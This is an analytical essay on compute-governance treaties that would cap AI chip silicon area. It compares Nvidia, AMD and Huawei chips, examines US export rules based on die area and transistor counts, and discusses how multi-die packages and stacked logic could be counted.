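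China could also catch up without making more silicon. Ahmad and Wagner project densities of 137.8 and 163.6 MTr/mm² for SMIC's next two processes, N+4 and N+5. If throughput rose in step with density, China's million square millimetres would go from 0.68 exaFLOPS to 0.83 and then 0.99. Better chip design could raise throughput as much on the present process, N+3. If N+3 chips matched the H100's throughput per transistor at the same clock speed, the same area would give about 1.0 exaFLOPS.

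Huawei's record so far gives little support to this hope. Its original Ascend 910 had a throughput of 0.70 TFLOPS per mm² in 2019, and its Ascend 950 had 0.68 in 2026. This is partly because Huawei lost access to TSMC and had to wait for SMIC to develop comparable processes, so the stagnation may not continue. But to catch up, China would have to improve faster than the United States. A treaty could help by banning processes denser than the best one now in use, so that SMIC could keep advancing while TSMC could not. A ban on all manufacturing improvements would instead make the present gap permanent.

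The parties can also negotiate unequal quotas. If the two countries split a combined limit of 2 million mm² equally and each made its 2026 chips, the United States would have 2.5 exaFLOPS and China 0.68. To give both the same compute, about 1.07 exaFLOPS each, the treaty would have to allot 0.43 million mm² to the United States and 1.57 million to China. This would reduce their combined compute by a third, because more of the silicon would go to China, whose chips provide less compute per mm².

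American negotiators would be unlikely to see that as neutral, given how much more compute their companies make now. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement must accommodate both countries' strategic interests, and they admit that their draft would give up the American lead in AI. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, their model for numerical caps, allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000. Japan came to resent its lower quota and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Unequal silicon quotas would be politically awkward for the same reason, even if they were meant to produce equal compute.

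One practical advantage of quotas over weights is that the parties can settle them by bargaining. They need to agree on only two numbers, not on the density of N+3. But a quota based on today's chips becomes outdated as each side's chips improve.

### Growth under a constant cap

A company with a fixed area of silicon has a strong incentive to get more arithmetic out of it. The most obvious way is to move to a denser process. Designers can also remove circuits that AI doesn't need, as Nvidia has already done extensively. In Nvidia's preliminary ratings, the H100 did 2,000 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second and 60 TFLOPS in the 64-bit format that scientists use. Rubin, with about twice the silicon, does only 250 trillion and 33 TFLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia has focused on low-precision floating-point arithmetic instead, and reports that Rubin's matrix units process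 twice as much data per clock cycle as Blackwell's.

Another way is to move circuits to dies that the cap might not count. Rubin's input/output circuits are already on separate dies. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia is also developing its own base dies for HBM, which would take over some memory control from the compute die. Nvidia claims this would free up 25% more area on the compute die. A cap that counted only compute dies would permit all of that growth.

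Companies could also run the same silicon faster by giving it more power. The A100 draws up to 0.48 watts per square millimetre of die and the H100 up to 0.86. Under a tight area cap, companies would have more reason to spend on extra electricity and cooling, since they couldn't buy more silicon instead.

Some of these changes would raise peak speed more than useful performance. Replacing cache with matrix units, for example, raises a chip's peak rating, but the units may spend more time waiting for data. An area cap would also make it harder to justify features such as the Ascend 950's hardware for easier programming, because they take up some of the limited area.

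Nvidia's chips give a rough estimate of how fast compute would grow under a constant cap. The table compares successive generations of TSMC's processes. The A100's 8-bit figure is for integers, and the later chips' figures are for floating-point numbers.

| Change of process | Chips | Years | Process density | Compute from the same area, 16-bit | Compute from the same area, 8-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
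| N7 to N5 family | A100 to H100 | 2020–2022 | × 1.5 | × 3.2 | × 3.2 |
| N5 family to N3 family | H100 to Rubin | 2022–2026 | × 1.6 | × 2.1 | × 4.5 |

A new process generation therefore brought two to four and a half times as much compute from the same area. Over the six years, 16-bit compute per square millimetre rose 6.6-fold, or about 37% a year, doubling every 2.2 years. Process density alone would have raised it by 16% a year. Some of the growth came without a new process, as it did from the H100 to the B200.

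The growth in compute per area depends on the precision users need. From the H100 to Rubin, it was about 20% a year at 16 bits and 46% at 8 bits. Developers who moved from the H100's 8-bit format to Rubin's 4-bit format would get nine times as many operations from the same area, or 73% more each year. Those operations are less precise, so they aren't nine times as useful.

A constant cap would still have removed a large part of Nvidia's actual growth. The B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 but has twice the logic silicon, so the same area would have provided at most 1.3 times the performance. Nvidia also sells more chips every year, which takes more silicon. But past growth may understate what Nvidia would do under a cap, because it has never had to treat silicon area as its scarcest resource.

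Updating density weights for each new process would remove some of this growth. If the weights had tracked density from N7 to N3P, 16-bit compute under the cap would have grown 2.7-fold in six years, or about 18% a year, instead of 6.6-fold. Updating the weights would also remove most of the reward for moving to a denser process, leaving the benefits of lower power use and higher clock speeds.

The alternative is to shrink the cap each year. To keep American compute constant while throughput per area rises by 37% a year, the cap would have to fall by 27% a year. But if the same cap applied to China, and Huawei's throughput per area stayed as flat as it has been since 2019, China's permitted compute would fall by almost four fifths in five years.

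## Die area and transistor counts in US export rules

US export rules already use die area in two ways. An October 2023 rule divides a chip's speed by its die area to identify advanced chips. A January 2025 rule multiplies die area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process, giving a node-weighted area. Neither rule limits how much silicon a company or country can make.

### Performance density

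The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports, wrote the first of these rules to replace limits it had set a year earlier. The old limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. CSET recounts that Nvidia legally designed chips for China around that criterion, so the Bureau dropped it and introduced two measures of the chip itself:

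total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The speed is the peak rate the manufacturer advertises for dense matrices. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value any of them gives.

Nvidia's H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Its die measures 814 mm², which gives a performance density of 19.4. Huawei's Ascend 910C does 781 trillion, for a TPP of 12,496. Its two dies total about 1,330 mm², so its performance density is about 9.4.

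The table gives the limits for data-centre chips. Their wording dates from February 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the foundry rule it had issued a month earlier.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
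| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Exporters of lower-tier chips can use a lighter procedure. The rule covers chips for other uses, such as gaming, only if their TPP is at least 4,800, and their exporters can also use the lighter procedure.

Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a performance density of 6.0, just above both upper limits. Every Nvidia and Huawei chip compared earlier is in the upper tier.

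TPP also removes the need to choose a number format, a choice that greatly changed the American lead in the earlier comparisons, because each chip's highest figure counts. Rubin's TPP is 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 bits, so the 8-bit figure is used. The fastest Ascend 950 has a slightly higher TPP at 16 bits than at 8 bits, so its 16-bit figure of 8,752 is used. Counting only compute dies, Rubin's performance density is about 88 and the Ascend 950's about 11, a ratio of eight. A treaty could use the same method, but it would rate each chip by its best format even if the buyer needed a different one.

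### What counts as die area

The applicable die area includes "all die area of logic dies" made on a process with non-planar transistors, such as the fin transistors in the SMIC and TSMC processes compared earlier. The definition doesn't mention caches or memory stacks. According to CSET, Assistant Secretary of Commerce Thea Rozman Kendler said in a November 2023 briefing that caches count and separate stacks of HBM don't. Cores that the manufacturer has switched off also count, since they are part of the die.

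The die area used to calculate performance density isn't weighted by process, so a square millimetre of SMIC's N+2 counts the same as one of TSMC's N3P. Logic dies made on older planar processes are excluded, which matters for packages that mix processes. For example, the original Ascend 910 has a performance density of 11.2 if only its compute die counts, but 8.2 if its I/O die also has non-planar transistors.

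### Why the Bureau divided by area

CSET suggests that officials worried about Chinese companies training large models on larger numbers of weaker chips. Officials could have lowered the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600, but that alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips that nobody wanted to control. Older chips generally do fewer operations per square millimetre, so dividing TPP by die area separates them from newer ones.

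The ratio also stays the same when a designer splits a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 limit, but would remain in the upper tier because its performance density would still be 19.4. Nvidia would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces to bring each below a TPP of 1,600. Putting those ten on one circuit board would make them subject to the controls again because, according to CSET, the limits apply to the whole board.

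Performance density can't serve as a cap on total compute, because the ratio is the same for one H100 as for a million. A cap would have to use total die area instead, which is 814 million mm² of logic die for a million H100s. The definition of applicable die area would work for that sum, but an area cap would give designers a reason to make dies smaller, whereas a limit on performance density gives them a reason to make dies larger.

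### Enlarging the die

Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are in the upper tier regardless of area. Below that threshold, a designer can avoid the upper tier by adding silicon. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 500 mm² has a performance density of 8.0. Increasing the area to 680 mm² at the same TPP lowers the density to 5.88, which puts the chip in the lower tier. The chip would need more than 2,500 mm², or about three dies at the reticle limit, to avoid the rule altogether.

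A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 can avoid the licence requirement much more easily. Only the last row of the table applies to it, and a die area of 750 mm² is enough to bring its performance density below that row's limit of 3.2. Nvidia could make such a chip without designing a new die, by disabling enough of an H100 to reduce its TPP to 2,399. The 814 mm² die would then have a performance density of 2.9, and the chip would need no licence under these limits.

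That approach wastes a lot of silicon, because a buyer would need 6.6 of these chips, with 6.6 times the die area, to match one H100 on paper. Under a cap on die area, no company would choose to make them.

### The foundry rule

A foundry knows the area of every die it makes, but it can't easily tell how fast the finished chip will run. CSET notes that foundries lack the technology to screen design files for TPP and performance density, so they rely mainly on what customers tell them. The 2023 rule therefore treated a design for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign, which the foundry had to investigate before making the chip.

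The Bureau of Industry and Security later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limits. The original Ascend 910 is a likely example. Its TPP is 5,120, but its compute die would hold only about 41 billion transistors at TSMC's N7 density, and slightly more on the N7+ process that Huawei used. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company combine them. The Bureau called the risk of customers misrepresenting their chips "not hypothetical". By then, TSMC had made dies that reached Huawei through another Chinese company, Sophgo.

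The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that a logic chip they export is an upper-tier data-centre chip if it is made at "16/14 nanometer" or below, or with non-planar transistors. The legal definitions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* tie "16/14 nanometer" to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap.

The original rule gave the foundry or packaging company three ways to overcome the presumption:

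- **A trusted designer vouches for the chip.** The designer attests to its TPP and performance density. The Bureau's first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia and Apple. Designers based in Taiwan or certain other countries could also qualify as "authorized" if they let the foundry report on them to the Bureau.
- **The foundry packages the chip itself.** It has to do so outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attest that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
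- **An approved packaging company packages the chip.** That company makes the same attestation about the transistor count. The first list had 24 companies.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028. It also appears to contain a drafting error, since one paragraph applies the presumption to packages below 30 billion transistors, the reverse of the Bureau's explanation.

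The rule also requires foundries to report each quarter how many AI chips they have sold for authorized designers. Multiplying those quantities by die area would give a running total of silicon area, but it would leave out chips from Nvidia and the other approved designers.

### Node-weighted area in law

The number that has to stay below 30 billion is the "aggregated approximated transistor count". For each die, the approximated count is the die's area multiplied by the number of transistors "that can be fabricated per square millimeter" on its process. The aggregated count is the sum over all the logic dies in the final package that were made at 16/14 nm or below or have non-planar transistors:

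aggregated count = sum of (process density × die area)

This is a node-weighted area, with density as the weight. Unlike a treaty cap, the limit applies to each package, and a company can make any number of them.

The table uses the densities given earlier to show how much silicon a package can contain before it reaches the threshold. It includes SMIC's processes for comparison.

| Process | Density (MTr/mm²) | Area with 30 billion transistors (mm²) |
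| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC N7 | 90.6 | 331 |
| SMIC N+2 | 93 | 323 |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | 265 |
| TSMC N5 | 137.6 | 218 |
| TSMC N3E | 215.6 | 139 |

The definition gives no formula or values for density. With the 171 MTr/mm² that analysts once derived from TSMC's claims for N5, the area limit on that process would be 175 mm² instead of 218 mm². A foundry has a reason to use a low density figure, because more of its customers' chips then fall below the limit.

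Multiplying area by process density also overstates the number of transistors in an AI chip. It gives 112 billion for the H100, which has 80 billion. The Bureau acknowledges that the method can greatly overstate the count, and lets companies estimate the number of transistors from the design file instead. This is more accurate but much less simple than measuring area, and the Bureau notes that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file.

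The transistor count makes it harder to escape the 2023 rule by enlarging the die. A 750 mm² die on N7 has an approximated count of 68 billion, so a foundry can't clear it by transistor count, however slow the chip is. A trusted designer can still get such a chip cleared by attesting to its low performance density. Another designer could pad the die with blank silicon and ask the foundry to count transistors from the design file, where blank areas add nothing to the count.

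A package below the transistor threshold can still be a powerful chip. On N5, a 218 mm² chip with the H100's performance density would have a TPP of about 4,200, which is in the upper tier. On N3P, the limit is about 134 mm², and a chip of that size with Rubin's performance density would have a TPP of about 11,700. These are rough upper estimates, because a small chip may need a larger share of its area for memory connections and Rubin has separate I/O dies. Such a chip would still legally need a licence wherever upper-tier chips do, but its transistor count would not alert the foundry.

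### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of American chip industry revenue, asked for several changes in March 2025. Some of its objections would also apply to a silicon cap.

**Dummy transistors.** Designers fill gaps in a layout with dummy transistors, which do nothing in the circuit but keep etching and polishing even across the die. The association wanted the Bureau to exclude them when counting toward the 30 billion transistors. They don't affect the count when a foundry multiplies area by density, but they could when it counts from the design file, because the rule then includes "both active and passive" transistors. As of August 2026, the legal definition still did not exclude them.

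**Test chips.** Foundries make chips to check their own processes and sometimes send them out for packaging. The association proposed exempting these chips if they are used only to check processes and are returned to the foundry. The return requirement would also be useful in a treaty, because inspectors could check that the chips came back.

**Shared wafers.** Several customers often split the cost of a wafer that carries prototypes of all their designs. Each design typically gets a few hundred dies per batch, which the association considers too few to support AI. It asked for an exemption and suggested, as a fallback, a limit of 600 bare dies or ten wafers per production run for each end user. That limit seems generous, because 600 working H100 dies would be enough for a small AI cluster and the proposal doesn't restrict how many runs a customer can join.

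When the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs the packaging company's attestation before it can ship the wafers. But the packaging company can't examine the final package until it has received the wafers and finished the work. The association pointed out that any earlier attestation can only describe the planned design. A treaty that counted the area of each die at the foundry would avoid this problem, but the count wouldn't show which dies were later packaged together.

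The association also requested an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considers unlikely to be used for AI training. It was willing to exclude chips with HBM or an equivalent from the exemption. On N5, 10 billion transistors take up 73 mm², less than the area of Apple's first N5 phone chip.

### The rules in late 2026

The foundry rule has outlasted the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader export rule that the Biden administration issued at almost the same time. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirmed that foundries still had to comply with it. Under the Bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), issued in April, designers could count as authorized without applying for approval until 31 December 2026, instead of 13 April. After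 that date, they would have to apply, and would keep the status for only 180 days after applying.

A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 keeps the presumption but narrows the ways to overcome it for chips from designers who are neither approved nor authorized, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Licence requirements for advanced chips now cover China and other countries in the groups that the 2023 rule targeted, as well as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

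Die area helps determine whether a chip needs a licence, but not whether an exporter to China is likely to get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that reopened sales of the H200, allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications. The Bureau can set performance limits here because the chips are finished, whereas a foundry can judge a chip only by its die and design.

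The November rule adds up hardware by TPP. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that operate as a unified whole count together. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or roughly 19 wafers at the output per wafer assumed earlier.

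## Counting silicon in packages with several dies

AI chip packages contain far more silicon than the dies that do the computing. AMD's MI300X, for example, has about 920 mm² of compute dies but about 14,000 mm² of silicon in total. A cap on silicon area would have to specify which pieces count, and that choice can matter more than the difference in density between SMIC's and TSMC's processes.

### Three packages taken apart

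Nvidia's B200 has the simplest layout. Its two compute dies, each about 800 mm², also contain the cache and most of the input/output (I/O) circuits. Eight stacks of HBM sit beside them, and small strips of silicon called bridges carry the wiring between neighbouring dies.

AMD, a competitor of Nvidia, spreads the same functions over more dies. In the MI300X, eight compute dies made on TSMC's N5 process sit on top of four I/O dies made on a 6 nm process, according to TechInsights' *AMD MI300 Family Adopts 3D Packaging*. The I/O dies hold cache and connect to eight HBM stacks through a silicon interposer. Wccftech's *AMD Instinct MI300X & MI300A AI Accelerators Detailed* describes the interposer as passive, meaning it has wires but no transistors. The article also counts 16 dummy dies, which are blank pieces of silicon between the memory stacks.

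Common estimates put each MI300X compute die at about 115 mm² and each I/O die at about 365 mm². The interposer figure of about 2,750 mm² is weaker because it comes from a pre-launch leak relayed by TweakTown, which also gave 320 to 360 mm² for each I/O die.

Huawei's Ascend 910C puts two dies like the 910B's in one package and doubles the memory, according to xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* (2025). TrendForce's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C Takes on NVIDIA as China’s AI Race Heats Up* (2025) relays an analyst's finding that the package has two silicon interposers and an organic base that joins them. Patel and colleagues estimate that 13 million HBM stacks would be enough for 1.6 million packages, which implies eight stacks per package. If each interposer carries one compute die and four stacks, its area must be at least their combined area, about 1,005 mm².

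Each HBM stack consists of memory (DRAM) dies on top of a logic die called the base die. TrendForce gives a footprint of about 85 mm² for the stacks on Huawei's 910B. The table uses this figure for every DRAM and base die, although newer stacks may be larger. The MI300X has 12 DRAM dies per stack, as does the package modelled in *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026), which has the same arrangement of dies. The table assumes eight per stack for the other two chips.

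| Package | Silicon | Process | Function | Total area (mm²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B200 | 2 compute dies | TSMC 4NP | Computing, cache, I/O | 1,600 (estimate) |
| B200 | 8 memory base dies | Unpublished | Connecting the memory | 680 (estimate) |
| B200 | 64 DRAM dies | DRAM | Memory | 5,440 (estimate) |
| B200 | Bridges | Unpublished | Wiring | Small, unpublished |
| MI300X | 8 compute dies | TSMC N5 | Computing | 920 (estimate) |
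| MI300X | 4 I/O dies | TSMC 6 nm | Cache, memory control, I/O | 1,460 (estimate) |
| MI300X | 8 memory base dies | 28 nm (estimate) | Connecting the memory | 680 (estimate) |
| MI300X | 96 DRAM dies | DRAM | Memory | 8,160 (estimate) |
| MI300X | 1 interposer | Unpublished | Wiring | 2,750 (leak) |
| MI300X | 16 dummy dies | None | Support and cooling | Unpublished |
| Ascend 910C | 2 compute dies | SMIC N+2 or TSMC 7 nm | Computing, cache, I/O | 1,330 (estimate) |
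| Ascend 910C | 8 memory base dies | Unpublished | Connecting the memory | 680 (estimate) |
| Ascend 910C | 64 DRAM dies | DRAM | Memory | 5,440 (estimate) |
| Ascend 910C | 2 interposers | Unpublished | Wiring | At least 2,010 (estimate) |

The MI300X package measures 76.8 × 72.0 mm, according to TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis*. That is about 5,530 mm², so the total area of silicon in the package is two and a half times the area of the package itself.

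AMD's newer MI455X has 12 logic dies on 2 nm and 3 nm processes (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026, *The EDA Primer*). ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* lists eight compute dies on TSMC's N2 and four dies on N3P: two "fabric and cache" dies underneath the compute dies and two I/O dies alongside. AMD hasn't disclosed the dies' areas, but it gives a total of 320 billion transistors. Nvidia's Rubin has 336 billion, according to Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly*. If those are all on Rubin's two compute dies, the density is about 210 million per mm². At that density, the MI455X would have about 1,500 mm² of logic. If Nvidia's total includes Rubin's separate I/O dies, the density is lower and AMD's area is probably larger.

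### Four counting rules

A treaty could draw the line in at least four places:

1. Compute dies only.
2. All advanced-process logic. This includes every logic die made at 16/14 nm or below or with non-planar transistors, which is roughly the cut-off in US export rules.
3. All logic. This adds I/O dies on older processes and the base dies of the memory stacks.
4. All silicon. This adds interposers and DRAM dies.

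For the MI300X, the first rule gives 8 × 115 = 920 mm². The second adds 1,460 mm² of I/O dies, for a total of 2,380 mm². The third adds 680 mm² of base dies, for a total of 3,060 mm². The fourth adds 8,160 mm² of DRAM and 2,750 mm² of interposer, for a total of 13,970 mm², which is 15 times the first figure.

The last three columns of the table show how much 16-bit compute each design would provide under a cap of one million mm². They use peak speeds of 2,500 TFLOPS for the B200 (an estimate), 1,307 for the MI300X and 781 for the 910C. The totals leave out the B200's bridges and the MI300X's dummy dies.

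| Rule | B200 (mm²) | MI300X (mm²) | 910C (mm²) | B200 (exaFLOPS) | MI300X (exaFLOPS) | 910C (exaFLOPS) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute dies only | 1,600 | 920 | 1,330 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| All advanced-process logic | 1,600 | 2,380 | 1,330 | 1.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| All logic | 2,280 | 3,060 | 2,010 | 1.10 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| All silicon | 7,720 | 13,970 | 9,460 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

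Counting only compute dies favours AMD, because AMD moved cache and I/O to other dies in the MI300X. Nvidia's H100 uses a process from the same N5 family but keeps those circuits on its main die. Under the same cap, the H100 would provide 1.21 exaFLOPS and the MI300X 17% more. If the I/O dies are also counted, the MI300X would provide less than half as much as the H100 and slightly less than Huawei's 910C.

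Density weights would make AMD's position worse. With N5 as the reference, TSMC's N6 has a weight of 0.78, so the MI300X has about 2,060 mm² of weighted area. A cap of one million weighted mm² would allow 0.63 exaFLOPS from the MI300X, compared with 0.87 from Huawei's 910C.

Counting all silicon favours the B200. Memory makes up most of the total for every package, and the B200 does much more computing with a similar amount of memory silicon. It also has no full-size interposer. Its lead over the 910C grows from 2.7 times under the first two rules to 3.9 times under the fourth.

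What the second rule counts depends on where the negotiators set the cut-off for "advanced". With a cut-off at 5 nm, the MI300X would count as 920 mm² again and the 910C would not count at all. With a cut-off at 16/14 nm, the second rule is harder to evade than the first, because a designer gains nothing by moving circuits to another advanced die, and moving them to an older process makes them larger and slower.

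### Interposers and blank silicon

Passive interposers are the easiest case because they contain no transistors and so do no computing. Manufacturers can make them on very old processes. Occamy, a research chip described in *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025), has compute dies made on a 12 nm process but a 65 nm interposer with four layers of wiring.

Counting interposers would also penalise one packaging method over another. AMD used a full interposer for years but switched to small bridges for the MI455X. ServeTheHome explains that a full interposer must be large enough to hold every die in the package, whereas bridges provide equally dense connections with only small slices of silicon. If all silicon counted, AMD could have made that switch just to reduce its counted area, without reducing the amount of computing hardware.

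Dummy dies raise the same problem. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's original Ascend 910 has two to keep the package uniform. A treaty could exclude any piece of silicon without transistors, but inspectors would have to open some packages to check that the pieces declared blank have none.

### Base dies that hold cache

AMD's lower dies are logic by any definition, since they contain transistors and control the flow of data. It is less clear whether they should count as computing hardware. The MI300X's four I/O dies share 256 MB of cache, as HotHardware's *AMD Instinct MI300 Series Architecture Deep Dive Reveal* notes. Nvidia's H100 has its cache on the compute die, so the cache's area would always be counted.

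For a treaty, counting the whole lower die is simpler than counting only the part that supports computing, and it removes the incentive to move circuits down into that die. For a partial count, an inspector would need the floor plan of every die to separate cache from memory controllers and network circuits. The partial count could also be much smaller. At the cache density measured on SMIC's N+3, 256 MB of cache would take up about 80 mm², less than 6% of the area of the MI300X's I/O dies.

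A rule that counted only compute dies would give companies an incentive to move circuits onto other dies. AMD's MI355X had 4 MB of level-2 cache on each compute die. In its successor, the MI455X, AMD moved this cache to the two dies underneath, with 96 MB in each, according to xpu.pub's *Ain't Too Proud*. AMD had good technical reasons for the change, since four compute dies can now share one cache. A company under a cap could make the same change to free up area on its compute dies.

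AMD also moved those lower dies from the N6 process to N3P, which is about twice as dense, in one generation. A weighted cap would therefore have to weight each die separately, because a single weight for the package would be wrong for either the compute dies or the lower ones.

### The logic die under the memory

The base die of an HBM stack passes data between the DRAM above it and the processor beside it. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* assumes a 28 nm process for the base dies of HBM3, so a rule that counts only advanced logic would exclude them. This changes with HBM4, because Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies on a 4 nm process and TSMC makes SK Hynix's on a 12 nm process.

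Counting HBM4 base dies as advanced logic would add a lot of area. The MI455X has 12 stacks, so base dies of 85 mm² each would add about 1,020 mm² to its estimated 1,500 mm² of other logic. Rubin has two thirds as much memory. If it uses eight stacks of the same size, their base dies would add 680 mm² to its 1,600 mm² of compute dies.

The argument for leaving base dies out of the count is that standard ones do no AI arithmetic. US officials have taken a similar view of separate HBM stacks. But Nvidia's planned base dies would take over some of the compute die's work. A possible compromise is to count custom base dies but exempt standard ones that any customer can buy. The count would then have to cover memory makers as well as foundries, since Samsung makes its own base dies.

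### The memory dies

DRAM dies take up the most silicon in all three packages. In the MI300X they make up 58% of the silicon, while the compute dies make up less than 7%. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* reports a similar imbalance in manufacturing emissions, attributing 53.2% of its modelled package's emissions to the DRAM dies and 28% to the logic dies.

A cap on all silicon would mostly limit memory. Reducing each of the MI300X's memory stacks from 12 DRAM dies to eight would save 2,720 mm², enough for the compute dies of almost three more chips. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to make chips with too little memory. If the parties want to limit memory, they could set a separate cap on it. DRAM also can't share a weighting system with logic, because its cells are very different from the standard cells that the Bohr metric uses.

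Published totals often count the area of a memory stack only once, however many dies it contains. TrendForce relays an estimate of about 4,020 mm² for a rumoured Huawei chip with four compute dies and 16 HBM stacks. That total includes 1,360 mm² of "DRAM area", which is the area the stacks would cover. If each stack contained eight DRAM dies and a base die, the memory alone would contain 12,240 mm² of silicon.

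### Logic stacked on logic

Huawei has begun to stack logic in a similar way. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), Tingbo He, head of Huawei's semiconductor business, defines the company's LogicFolding method as splitting digital, analog and memory circuits across vertically stacked layers.

The factory aligns two wafers face to face, presses them together and heats them slowly. The insulating surfaces bond, and the copper pads on each side expand until they fuse (He, 2026, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*). In the Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip, these pads are 1.5 micrometres apart and make 50 million connections, although only 10 to 15% of them carry signals. A signal that once had to cross hundreds of micrometres of wire can drop a few micrometres to the other die.

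Each of the Kirin 9050 Pro's two dies measures 11.13 × 10.84 mm, or 120.65 mm², according to IT之家. The chip would count as 121 mm² under a rule based on footprint and 241 mm² under a rule that includes every layer. The previous chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro, has a single die of about 140 mm². The new chip would therefore count as 14% less silicon than the old one by footprint, but 72% more by layer.

By Huawei's own density figures, that 72% increase in silicon yields only about a third more transistors. One reason is that the lower die appears to use the older N+2 process. Another is that the vertical connections take up space. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that about 80,000 of them pass through the lower die, and that the clearance around them takes up about 8% of that die's usable area.

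A per-layer rule would therefore remove much, but not all, of the benefit of stacking. Shorter wires let circuits run faster, and the top speed of Huawei's fastest core rose from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz. The chip's AI unit improved much more, from 29 to 70 trillion operations per second, but Huawei gave it four large cores in place of one large and two small ones, and a per-layer rule would count the extra silicon.

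LogicFolding also makes a compute-die rule hard to apply. The lower die is mostly cache and I/O (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). But Bùi explains that each major block spans both dies, with most of the fastest core's execution units on the upper die and its caches directly below. A treaty that counted only the upper die would leave out half of a single processor.

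The count also depends on whether it is made before or after bonding. Huawei bonds whole wafers before cutting them, so an inspector who counted wafers or dies after bonding would count one for every two the factory had started. Counting wafer starts avoids this problem. Bonding whole wafers can also join a working die to a faulty one, which a count of good die area would have to account for. If 70% of the dies on each wafer worked and the defects were unrelated, only 49% of the pairs would have two working dies.

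### Huawei's density roadmap

Huawei's density figures for stacked chips are hard to compare with those of foundries, partly because Huawei uses a different formula. It calculates density as 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height), while the Bohr metric has 1.474 in place of 2. For SMIC's N+3, Huawei's formula gives 2,000,000 ÷ (57 × 228) = 154 MTr/mm², almost exactly the 155 that Huawei states for the Kirin 9030 Pro. The difference in formula explains nearly all of the gap between Huawei's figure and the 113.4 that Ahmad and Wagner calculated for the same process.

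Dividing Huawei's figures by 1.36 puts them on the Bohr scale. The 238 MTr/mm² that Huawei claims for the Kirin 9050 Pro becomes 175 MTr/mm², which still includes two layers of transistors over one footprint.

Ahmad and Wagner report that Huawei's roadmap for stacked chips reaches 215 MTr/mm² by 2030 and 295 in 2031. These figures are apparently already on the Bohr scale, since otherwise the 2030 density would be lower than the one Huawei claims for 2026. He projects 400 MTr/mm² or more by 2035, which also converts to about 295 on that scale.

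Ahmad and Wagner object that a company can raise such footprint densities by adding layers, without improving its process. Measured the same way, AMD's MI450X, which stacks an N2 die on an N3P die, already exceeds Huawei's 2031 target by more than 50%. The table divides each figure by the number of layers.

| Chip or target | Layers | Density per footprint, Bohr scale (MTr/mm²) | Average per layer (MTr/mm²) |
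| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kirin 9030 Pro, 2025 | 1 | 113 | 113 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro, 2026 | 2 | 175 | 88 |
| Huawei's target for 2030 | 2 (assumed) | 215 | 108 |
| Huawei's target for 2031 | 2 or 3 | 295 | 148 or 98 |
| AMD MI450X, 2026 | 2 | 460 | 230 |

Huawei could reach its 2030 target with two layers no denser than N+3. For the jump in 2031, Ahmad and Wagner suggest a third layer, some use of EUV or a much denser process. With three layers, N+3 would again be dense enough. A footprint cap would permit all this growth, but it would help AMD even more because AMD already stacks much denser layers.

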